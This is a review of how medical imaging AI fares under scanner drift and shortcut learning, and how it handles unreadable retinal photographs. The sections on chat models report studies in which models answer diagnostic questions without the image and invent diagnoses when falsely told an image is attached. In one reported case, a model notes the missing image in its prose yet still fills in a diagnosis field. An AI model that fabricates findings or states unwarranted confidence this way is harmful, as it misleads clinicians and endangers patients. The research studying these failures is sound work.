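For a yes-or-no question, each of these repairs applies a single increasing function to every score, so it cannot change the ranking or the AUROC. It also keeps the order of confidence among images that the model calls normal both before and after recalibration. Recalibration can change how confident the positive calls are relative to the negative ones, which helps in choosing a cut-off, but it cannot separate a confident miss from healthy patients with similar scores.

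### A new mammography scanner

Breast screening gives the clearest evidence of drift in practice, because screening programmes track the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five UK screening services. The system would have recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic model. Differences between the two groups of women could explain part of the gap.

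The researchers then ran the system on new mammograms from the winter of 2023–24 at 12 London sites, without letting it influence care. They had set its thresholds on data from about 2016. After about two weeks, the system's recall rates at the two services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the older data under a comparable definition of cancer, so the problem was mainly the threshold.

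The researchers reset the threshold, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. In the following weeks, the first reader recalled 4.7% at both services. The system recalled 6.7% at one service, which met the target, and 10% at the other, which exceeded it by more than three points. Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift to changes over the intervening years, including new scanners, more specific human readers and a different mix of cases.

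The researchers also checked calibration in subgroups of the older data and found no worrying differences at the thresholds they used. The system flagged Asian women and women aged 50 to 59 somewhat too often, but mostly at thresholds outside the range the researchers used. Its scores were not perfectly calibrated as estimates of the probability of cancer.

Resetting a threshold works only if the model still ranks cases as well on images from the new scanner. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports substantial drops in AUROC, a measure of that ranking, on real mammograms from unfamiliar scanners. The size of the drop varied between scanners. Conventional stress tests on altered images suggested almost no loss. Tests that simulated the new scanner's images predicted the direction of the change for 96% of model and scanner combinations, but underestimated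 its size.

### Realigning scores without labels

In screening, a hospital may wait months or years to learn who had cancer, so it cannot quickly recalibrate the model against outcomes. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs only the model's scores. The method replaces each score from the new scanner with the score at the same percentile on a reference scanner. If the top 5% of scores begin at 0.30 on the new scanner and at 0.60 on the reference, a new score of 0.30 becomes 0.60.

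The researchers, some of whom worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, trained a breast cancer model and set its threshold on Hologic images so that sensitivity equalled specificity. They then tested it on images from three other manufacturers' scanners. The AUROC held up on all three, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced. Realignment largely restored the balance. On one scanner it also raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. On the other two the index barely changed, so realignment exchanged one kind of error for the other without improving the model overall.

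The expected calibration error was 0.13 on the reference scanner, 0.29 on a new scanner and 0.14 after realignment. Realignment nearly restored the reference level of calibration, but that level was already poor. Cancer was present in 22.7% of the training images but only 2.5% of the reference images, a difference that would tend to make the predicted probabilities too high.

As few as 250 cases from the new scanner gave good results, and 500 gave nearly the best possible. When a simulated software update suddenly made the images sharper, the method quickly returned the model to its intended balance, using a rolling window of the previous two weeks' cases (about 500).

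Matching percentiles makes the model flag about the same share of patients as it did on the reference scanner. If disease is twice as common at the new hospital, the method treats the additional high scores as a scanner effect and lowers them. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore warn against applying the method automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown. The method also preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot reverse a drop in AUROC.

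### What drift monitors can see

A drift monitor compares recent images with a reference set and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. Some monitors compare the classifier's scores and others compare features that a separate network extracts from the images, so neither kind requires diagnoses.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches on chest radiographs, mammograms and retinal photographs. Comparing scores detected changes in prevalence better than comparing features did. But it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of men and women on chest radiographs. With 250 examinations, it detected only 25% of changes in the mix of mammography scanners, while most of the feature comparisons detected at least 80%. With 1,000 images, a combination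 of the two approaches detected more than 80% of changes of nearly every type.

How well feature comparison works depends on the network that produces the features. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested three detectors on retinal images and found that comparing features was less accurate than comparing scores. Roschewitz and colleagues got better results with networks trained without labels, which seem to keep more detail that is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

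An alarm that doesn't identify the cause of drift is of limited use, because different causes can require opposite corrections. Suppose a new scanner raises every score. Software that treats this as higher prevalence will raise the scores further, whereas realignment would lower them. To identify the cause, the researchers estimated the new prevalence, resampled the reference set to match it and compared the images again. If the difference disappeared, they attributed it to prevalence. With 500 images, this method correctly identified prevalence changes 85% of the time on average. It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population.

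Images can also change without performance getting worse. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) checked how often AUROC stayed within its normal range on chest radiographs, with and without an alarm.

| Finding | AUROC in normal range, no alarm | AUROC in normal range, alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |
| Edema | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% |

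The alarm was informative for an enlarged heart, but AUROC was also outside its range in 29% of the periods without an alarm. For pneumothorax, every alarm was false when judged by AUROC, although a stable AUROC does not rule out a shifted threshold.

Monitoring can completely miss score changes in a small subgroup. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, often used to compare scores, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, the gap must reach about 0.07 to be significant at the 5% level. If a subgroup makes up 2% of the images, even a complete change in its scores can move the overall distribution by at most 0.02, apart from chance variation. More new images would not solve this, because with 2,000 reference images the required gap never falls below 0.03.

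A subgroup on which the model has always performed poorly causes no drift. If untreated pneumothoraces already received low scores in the reference set, the monitor won't flag low scores for new cases.

### Is local recalibration enough?

Recalibrating a model on local patients corrects its average error but can make the error for a subgroup larger. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 10% probability of disease. In a group of 900 of them, 5% have the disease, and in the remaining subgroup of 100, 30% do. That makes 75 patients with the disease out of 1,000, so recalibration changes the 10% to 7.5%. The larger group's probability is now 2.5 percentage points too high instead of 5, but the subgroup's is 22.5 points too low instead of 20.

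A hospital can avoid this by recalibrating the subgroup separately, if it knows which patients belong to the subgroup. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tried this with scanners, which are easy to identify. They ran a commercial program on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three devices, first with one threshold for all three and then with a separate threshold for each.

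| Device | Cancers | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold | Specificity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 92.0% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 83.1% |

Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly raised overall sensitivity. On the Philips device, the program found 27 of 35 cancers instead of 23, while the radiologists had found 33. Blum and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to stop using the program on some devices. The company had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

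The case against the Philips device is weaker than its sensitivity alone suggests. Its threshold also gave the highest specificity, so a lower threshold might have found more cancers but raised more false alarms. Its sensitivity and specificity averaged 84.6%, only two to three points below the other devices. With 35 cancers, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used for testing, which tends to inflate the results for all three devices.

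*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026), a study of tissue slides, sets a stricter standard for such repairs. It counts a correction as helpful only if it clearly improves specificity at the fixed threshold without materially worsening the separation of malignant lesions from the rest. The study also measures whether scores for benign lesions drift more than scores for other lesions, in which case no single adjustment would be right for both groups.

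Realigning scores takes a few hundred local cases, but the precision of the estimated calibration intercept depends mainly on how many patients have the disease. At 1% prevalence, 500 patients include about five with the disease, and the estimated odds of disease could be too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4. Reducing this uncertainty to about 20% takes 100 patients with the disease, or 10,000 patients in total.

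Checking sensitivity in a subgroup takes longer still. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring a subgroup's sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their London trial found 73 such cancers in total. For a subgroup that made up 5% of the women, the two services would need 200,000 to 300,000 examinations, which would take roughly three to four years at the trial's pace.

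## Whether large pretrained image and language models avoid shortcuts

Most classifiers described so far learned from images paired with a short list of disease labels. Newer systems first learn from large collections of images, reports or general text, and developers then adapt them to a diagnostic task.

Some of these systems, such as RAD-DINO, are image encoders trained without labels. They turn a radiograph into a list of numbers, and researchers train a small classifier on those numbers, often just a weighted sum for each disease. Image–text models, often called CLIP-based after the general-purpose system they copy, learn to give a radiograph and its report similar lists of numbers. Chat models such as GPT-5 pass an encoder's output to a language model, which answers questions about the image.

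Large pretrained models may use fewer shortcuts, but pretraining does not rule them out. An encoder trained without labels has no diagnosis to predict, so its training does not reward it for treating a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Radiology reports usually name the drain and the pneumothorax as separate findings, which could help a model tell them apart, much as Seah and colleagues think the 124 labels helped Annalise CXR. But the encoder's features can still contain the drain, and a small classifier trained on them later can use it. Drains and pneumothorax also tend to appear in the same reports, so a model could still learn to associate them. A model that includes a language model may also guess the answer from the wording of the question.

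### Six image–text models with and without drains

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget and colleagues tested six image–text models on pneumothorax without training them further. They measured the similarity between each radiograph's embedding and the embeddings of two phrases, "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", then used a softmax to turn the two similarities into a probability.

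Five of the six models detected pneumothorax better on images with drains. The gap was 0.09 to 0.30 in area under the precision–recall curve, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had a below-chance AUROC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR, so its lack of a gap does not show that it is robust. Differences in prevalence may explain part of the smaller gaps, because the rescaling does not fully correct for them. In a later count based on the same drain labels, 14% of images with a drain showed a pneumothorax, compared with 7% of those without.

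Three of the models, CXR-CLIP, CheXzero and MedCLIP, gave every image a probability near 0.5, although CheXzero and MedCLIP ranked the images reasonably well. A likely reason is that the probabilities were calculated without the large constant by which image–text models usually multiply the similarities during training. With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the difference between the two similarities, which normally lie between −1 and 1. Without the constant, a difference of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.52, and even the largest possible difference, 2, gives only 0.88.

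A probability near 0.5 from such a model therefore doesn't mean the case is doubtful. A hospital that deferred every prediction with less than 90% confidence would defer all of them. Recalibration could spread the scores out again but would not close the gap between patients with and without drains.

### MedCLIP layer by layer

In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP using linear probes, the simple classifiers mentioned earlier. On NIH radiographs, the final probe had an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.839 overall, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the 0.17 in the original drain audit.

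The two gaps are not directly comparable, however. If both subgroups had been compared with the same images, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two subgroup AUROCs, 0.830, but it is 0.839. The researchers therefore seem to have compared drained pneumothoraces with other images that had a drain, and undrained ones with images that had none. A model that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both comparisons and show no gap.

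The shortcut would do the most harm in pairs where one patient has an untreated pneumothorax and the other has a drain but no pneumothorax. The published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.85 across all pairs in which only one patient has a drain, but they don't include a separate value for this kind of pair. Errors in the drain labels would also make a real gap look smaller.

Pedersen and colleagues used the layer-by-layer method of Boland and colleagues to see where in the network a shortcut might arise. They placed a probe after each of the encoder's 16 blocks and one at the end. Confidence was again the distance of the probability from 0.5. A drain is a small object, so its effect should appear in later layers, like that of the artificial square.

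On images with a pneumothorax, confidence rose late, from the 13th block, whether or not there was a drain, so the probes may have been responding to real signs of disease. Among images without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher when there was a drain. The measure doesn't distinguish between the two answers, so this could mean more confidence in either one.

The researchers also trained probes on PadChest to detect an enlarged heart (AUROC 0.905) and pneumothorax (0.875). Calibration was poor in all three settings. It was worst for pneumothorax in PadChest, but the test set had only 82 positive images, four of them from one of the two scanner manufacturers, so those calibration curves are unreliable.

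### Answers without an image

Chat models can sometimes correctly answer a question about an image they never received. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with quiz questions from medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell from 80.9% to 67.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.0% to 65.0%. Many of these questions describe the patient, so a doctor could also answer some of them without the image.

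The researchers therefore picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered from the text alone. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so GPT-5 kept 38% of its advantage over guessing when the image was removed. When the researchers also replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its accuracy fell to 20%, which suggests that it had relied on familiar combinations of questions and options. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is the safer response.

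Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, across six medical and general benchmarks. These ratios overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model with 75% accuracy would keep two thirds of it by guessing at random. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on that benchmark's held-out questions, so a high score there is poor evidence that a model can read radiographs.

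Models can also invent a diagnosis when the image is missing. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, told three models that an image was attached when there was none, described the patient's age, sex and race, and asked for a diagnosis, which the models could leave blank. GPT-5.4 named a disease for all 12 patient descriptions and all three types of image, though not in every response. When told a chest X-ray was attached, it named pneumothorax in 54 of 100 responses for a 32-year-old white man and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100 for a Black man of the same age. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely named a disease.

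Claude Opus 4.7 also declined in most cases, but it named melanoma in 94 of 100 responses for a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole". When Vohra changed the phrase to "skin lesion", the model declined every time. In 62 of the 94 responses, it noted in the written explanation that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only that field would miss the warning.

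Sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the US, and melanoma among older white men, so the models' answers may reflect real prevalence. Vohra points out that the test cannot distinguish this from bias, but in either case, demographic prevalence cannot replace the information missing when an image fails to upload.

Simple checks can catch some missing images. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a check that recognises a blank image by the lack of variation between its pixels. Without the check, the model Aya-Vision-32B suggested bowel gas or soft tissue as explanations for "opacities" in a blank image. With the check in place, it did not answer.

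### Answers after the image changes

Swapping the image is a better test than removing it, because the model still receives a radiograph. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each yes-or-no question but replaced the radiograph with another patient's. A model that relied only on the finding would keep its correct answer if the new patient had the same label and change it if the new patient had the opposite label. The researchers also blacked out the area where radiologists had marked the finding. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed.

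| System | Same label | Opposite label | Finding hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO with a simple classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 40.0% (25 answers) |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first four systems used the image, but kept about half of their correct answers when the label was reversed. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about equally often in both swaps, and LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, higher than either of these two models.

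The swaps do not rule out a drain shortcut, because the researchers matched the replacement images on the finding alone. A model whose answer changes with the label could be responding to a device that often accompanies the finding. RAD-DINO's low figure when the finding was hidden might suggest that it relied on something else in the image, but the rest of the radiograph can also contain real evidence. In a separate test on 100 images, one radiologist changed 13% of their correct answers when the area was hidden, and another changed 38%.

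Gemma-4 depended more on the marked area in standard radiographs, where it changed 72% of its correct answers, than in front-to-back radiographs, where it changed 21%. Front-to-back radiographs are mostly portable scans of sicker patients, and they showed different findings from the standard ones, which may explain part of the gap. Accuracy differed between men and women by at most 5.9 percentage points, and the largest difference was in a text-only model that received no images.

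### Two models that found no pneumothorax

A model can also miss every case of a disease in a test set. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested open models on seven findings in NIH radiographs. Of 432 images with a pneumothorax, Lingshu-7B detected 67% and MedGemma-4B 38%. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected none, and their explanations often described healthy lungs in fluent medical language. These two models also detected none of 432 pneumothoraces in a second collection, where radiologists had outlined the trapped air.

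Kale and Bajwa then trained probes on the models' internal features and concluded that the two failing models represent pneumothorax internally but suppress it in their answers. Their drain results weaken this conclusion. When only pneumothoraces without a drain counted as positive, the probes for the failing models had AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.42, no better than chance. For Lingshu, the AUROC fell from 0.786 to 0.598, and for MedGemma from 0.819 to 0.631. These figures are rough because only 92 images showed a pneumothorax without a drain, and models assigned the drain labels.

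The researchers treat the second collection as the decisive test, and on it the probes for the failing models reached 0.72 and 0.75. But a radiologist's outline proves only that air is present, and a patient with trapped air can still have a drain. The probes also show only what information the features contain, not whether a model uses the drain when it answers.

### Confidence from probabilities and confidence in words

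A chat model can provide a confidence score in several ways. For a yes-or-no question, software can read the probability that the model assigns to "yes" or "no" as the first word of its answer. The software can also ask the question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage.

The confidence calculated from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output probabilities was misleading. On equal numbers of images with and without a pneumothorax, its confidence averaged 97.6%, but its accuracy was only 50%. Lingshu, built from the same base model, was much better calibrated, with 84.1% confidence and 76.7% accuracy. Different medical training can therefore lead to very different calibration.

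Lotfinia and colleagues found that, in all four systems that used the image, output probabilities were lower for correct answers that depended on the marked finding than for correct answers that did not. For Qwen3-VL-32B, average confidence was 82.3% when hiding the finding changed the answer and 93.5% when it did not. Some of this gap is expected, since a less confident answer is easier to change. Still, choosing the most confident answers would not select those based on the marked finding.

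The most detailed evidence on confidence stated in words comes from *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open models on questions about medical images. Among the mid-sized models, stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.243 on questions with fixed answers and 0.419 on open-ended ones. Asking each question 20 times improved calibration overall, but all eight models were still overconfident. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence was better calibrated than output probabilities. This does not contradict Byun and colleagues, because repeated sampling is a different method from using output probabilities.

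Recalibration reduced the errors in stated confidence to about 0.04 but did not change the ranking of right and wrong answers. On questions with fixed answers, stated confidence had a failure-detection AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60 in the three mid-sized models. Byun and colleagues improved the ranking by adding a measure of whether the answer was grounded in the image, which raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all models and both kinds of confidence.

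Training can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Carman (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two models partly by showing them questions with and without the image. Their calibration error fell by at least 60%, and their ability to separate right from wrong answers improved by at least 26%. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning and found a substantial improvement for written reports. Neither result shows whether stated confidence is lower when a model misses an untreated pneumothorax.

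### What scale has changed

Larger models can recognise more disease, but the gain varies. In Kale and Bajwa's tests, MedGemma detected 38% of pneumothoraces with 4 billion adjustable weights and 57% with 27 billion. Qwen2.5-VL detected none with 7 billion and 4% with 72 billion. Mistral-Small-4, the largest system in the image-swap study, was less accurate than the simple classifier that used RAD-DINO's features.

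Scale has not reliably improved calibration. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL model that Byun and colleagues tested, accuracy rose from 56% to 65% and average confidence rose from 86% to 95%, so both models were about 30 points too confident. These comparisons cover open models with at most 38 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

Newer generations have also improved, and Gu and colleagues found modest gains even in tests designed to remove shortcuts. Results for the current generation are still sparse. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.73 for chest X-ray findings and 0.65 for the position of lines and tubes. Three other systems scored 0.78 to 0.81 on lines and tubes. Neither score separates treated from untreated pneumothoraces.

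None of these studies shows that scale removes the drain shortcut. A direct test would compare a current model's answers on pneumothoraces with and without a drain, using the same comparison images for both. Synthetic radiographs could make the test cleaner, because researchers could add or remove a drain and leave the lung unchanged. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) already uses synthetic clinical photographs to check GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 for missed and invented findings.

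## Rejecting poor images in diabetic retinopathy screening

A confidence score reflects a classifier's assessment of an image. In screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, software adds a safeguard before classification by checking whether a photograph is good enough to read. If it is not, the software withholds a diagnosis. A photograph that a person or the software judges too poor for a diagnosis is called ungradable.

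### The disease and the photograph

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The first visible signs are usually microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls. Bleeding and fatty deposits called exudates can follow. In proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed into the eye. Diabetes can also cause macular edema, swelling of the central part of the retina.

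A retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil. A small pupil lets in too little light, and a cataract, which is a clouding of the lens, blurs the image. Both are more common in older people. Eye drops can dilate (widen) the pupil but cannot clear a cataract.

Diabetic retinopathy can progress before a person notices symptoms, so health services screen people who still see well. England invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over, and 82.7% of those invited in 2017–18 took part, according to *Diabetic Eye Screening Attendance Among Minority Ethnic and Other Inequality-Affected Populations*. Staff dilate the pupils and take two photographs of each eye, and up to three people grade the images. Referable disease means retinopathy beyond the mild stage or disease of the macula. People with referable disease or ungradable images go to a hospital eye service after a further grader confirms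 the referral. The others receive a new invitation after a year or two.

In the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. Autonomous systems are meant to help by putting a camera and a classifier in family doctors' offices, where nobody on the staff can read a retinal photograph.

### From camera to referral

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how an operator with four hours of training takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the centre of the macula.

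Separate detectors then check whether the photographs show the right area of the retina and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. Within seconds, the operator learns whether the set passes and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. After three failed attempts, the operator dilates the patient's pupils with drops and tries up to three more times.

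Only a set that passes goes to the disease classifier. Most of its detectors are neural networks, each trained to find one sign of the disease, such as bleeding or exudates. A second algorithm combines their outputs to report whether more than mild disease was detected. People with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result should be tested again later. If the software cannot give a result even after the pupils are dilated, the patient should also see an eye-care provider. The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, warns that the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as a cataract.

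A stricter threshold for passing images keeps more blurred ones from reaching the classifier but sends more people for drops, retakes and referrals. A developer can set the threshold at the quality level below which the classifier's accuracy becomes unacceptable, or train the check on images that people have marked as gradable or ungradable. Abràmoff and colleagues say the aim is images good enough for the classifier to rule the disease in or out, but they give no numerical cut-off. The company froze the whole system before the trial began, so nobody could adjust the check to improve the results.

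### Three sensitivities from the same patients

The reported accuracy of such a system depends on how researchers count people whose images it rejects. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. Ten of those 100 have ungradable images, and the classifier finds 81 of the other 90. Of the 900 people without the disease, 90 have ungradable images, and the classifier correctly clears 729 of the other 810.

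| People with ungradable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 81/90 = 90% | 729/810 = 90% |
| Referred to a specialist | 91/100 = 91% | 729/900 = 81% |
| Sent home | 81/100 = 81% | 819/900 = 91% |

Referring everyone catches the ten people with disease, but the specialist also has to examine 90 people without it. Sending everyone home gives the highest specificity because it counts the 90 people without disease as correctly cleared, though no one examined them.

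In practice, some people never reach the specialist. If s is the sensitivity on gradable images, u the share of diseased people with ungradable images, and a the share of those people whom a specialist examines, then

overall sensitivity = s × (1 − u) + a × u

With half of the rejected people examined, the clinic's sensitivity is 0.81 + 0.05 = 86%. (This assumes that the specialist misses nothing and that everyone with a positive result attends.)

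The best threshold for the quality check also depends on a. Suppose a looser check accepts five of the ten poor sets of images, and the classifier finds disease in two of those five people. If every rejected person sees a specialist, the looser check lowers sensitivity from 91% to 88%, because the classifier misses disease in the other three. If every rejected person goes home, the looser check raises sensitivity from 81% to 83%. A strict check is therefore safer only where the people it rejects get an examination.

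### The pivotal trials of IDx-DR and EyeArt

IDx funded the IDx-DR trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in 2017. Professional photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them. The photographers also took OCT scans to measure retinal thickness.

The software gave a diagnosis for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 participants with a reference grade, though 23.6% of participants needed their pupils dilated. Among those 819, it detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The specificity was 90.7% after the researchers corrected for having recruited extra high-risk patients. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset whose reference grades came from the same photographs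 that the software analysed.

The software rejected the images of 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. If a clinic refers all 33, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88.0%) reach a specialist. If it sends them home, 83.2% do. The gap is smaller than in the invented clinic because the software rejected fewer people.

Another 40 participants had no reference grade, so nobody can say whether the software was right about them. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if it had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below their 85% target but above the 75% they had to rule out.

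*Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021) tested a second product, EyeArt, on 893 people at 15 primary care and eye care centres, using the same kind of reference standard. Without dilation, sensitivity for more than mild disease was 95.5% and specificity was 85.0%. The software could grade 87.4% of eyes without dilation and 97.4% after operators dilated the pupils of people with ungradable results. These are percentages of eyes, whereas the 96.1% for IDx-DR is a percentage of people, so the figures do not show which system rejects fewer patients.

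A later version of EyeArt gives the operator feedback on image quality during photography. In the company's summary for the FDA (2023), about 90% of participants received a result without dilation and 99% after dilation where needed. The summary also reports a worst-case analysis that counts every ungradable eye as an error. With one of the cameras, the software detected disease in 68 of the 72 diseased eyes that were gradable, or 94.4%. Two more diseased eyes were ungradable, and counting them as missed lowers the figure to 91.9%.

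Results from ordinary practice often leave out patients whose images can't be graded. *From validation to public health impact* cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89%, but these figures cover only gradable images. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports accuracy for one group of patients with and without those who had unanalysable images or no image, using an ophthalmologist's examination as the reference. Including them lowered sensitivity and specificity at every level of disease.

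### Google's system in Thai clinics

Both pivotal trials used trained operators under a research protocol. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how nurses at eleven Thai clinics used a Google system on busy screening days. The nurses had previously assessed the photographs themselves, with varying skill at recognising retinopathy, and then sent them to an ophthalmologist for review.

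In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the images nurses submitted. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. The developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong diagnoses, and the system rejected some photographs that the nurses thought a person could have read.

Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to another hospital on another day. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and some were frustrated at having to refer people whose eyes looked healthy to them. The software ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections added delays. Some of the referrals were probably necessary, since a nurse can also overlook disease in a poor photograph. But the study shows that an image-quality threshold that protects the classifier's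 accuracy can create extra travel for patients and extra work for staff.

The 21% is a share of images, while IDx-DR's 4% rejection rate is a share of people, so the two are not directly comparable. The IDx-DR operators also had up to six attempts and could use dilating drops.

A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the Google system's accuracy in 7,651 patients seen in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, accuracy was 94.7%. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* gives the system's sensitivity as 91.4% and its specificity as 95.4%. Thai retina specialists, who checked every image as a safety measure, had a specificity of 95.5%.

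The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, some for retinopathy and others for ungradable images or poor eyesight. A system can therefore detect disease accurately and still refer many patients for other reasons. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists as an open question whether immediate results make patients more likely to attend their referral appointments. Attendance at these appointments determines *a* in the formula above.

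### Seven algorithms on US veterans

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies on photographs of 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. The researchers had invited 23 companies and agreed not to reveal which company made which algorithm.

Human graders found 2.5% of screening visits ungradable in Atlanta, where every patient's pupils were dilated, and 16.2% in Seattle, where dilation was not routine. Dilation is probably the main reason for the difference, but the Atlanta technicians were also trained extensively and retook poor photographs.

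Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% across the algorithms, lower than in the pivotal trials, but this range partly measures how well the algorithms agreed with human graders about which images were too poor to read. A visit counted as positive if the original grader had found any retinopathy, even mild, or had called the images ungradable. Reading a poor photograph as normal therefore lowered an algorithm's sensitivity as much as missing retinopathy did. According to the published counts, 54% of the positive visits in Seattle were ungradable.

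The results for advanced disease do not have this problem. Three specialists regraded a sample of 735 visits, and Lee and colleagues compared sensitivity on gradable images only. The veterans' usual graders missed no case of moderate or worse retinopathy. Three of the seven algorithms did about as well, but the worst one missed 25.6% of proliferative cases (11 of 43).

### Eight systems in London

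*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in North East London. South Asian people made 39% of the visits, White people 32% and Black people 17%. The systems are proposed for triage. The software would clear low-risk people, and human graders would review everyone else, including those whose images the software could not assess.

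The table gives the share of visits that each system flagged for a human grader. The last column is an estimate, based on the published percentages, for the roughly 5,600 visits that human graders had found ungradable.

| System | Referable disease, all ages | Referable disease, aged 75+ | No referable disease | Ungradable to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 97.9% | 69.5% | 84% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.5% | 39.8% | 96% |
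| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 93.7% | 60.1% | 77% |
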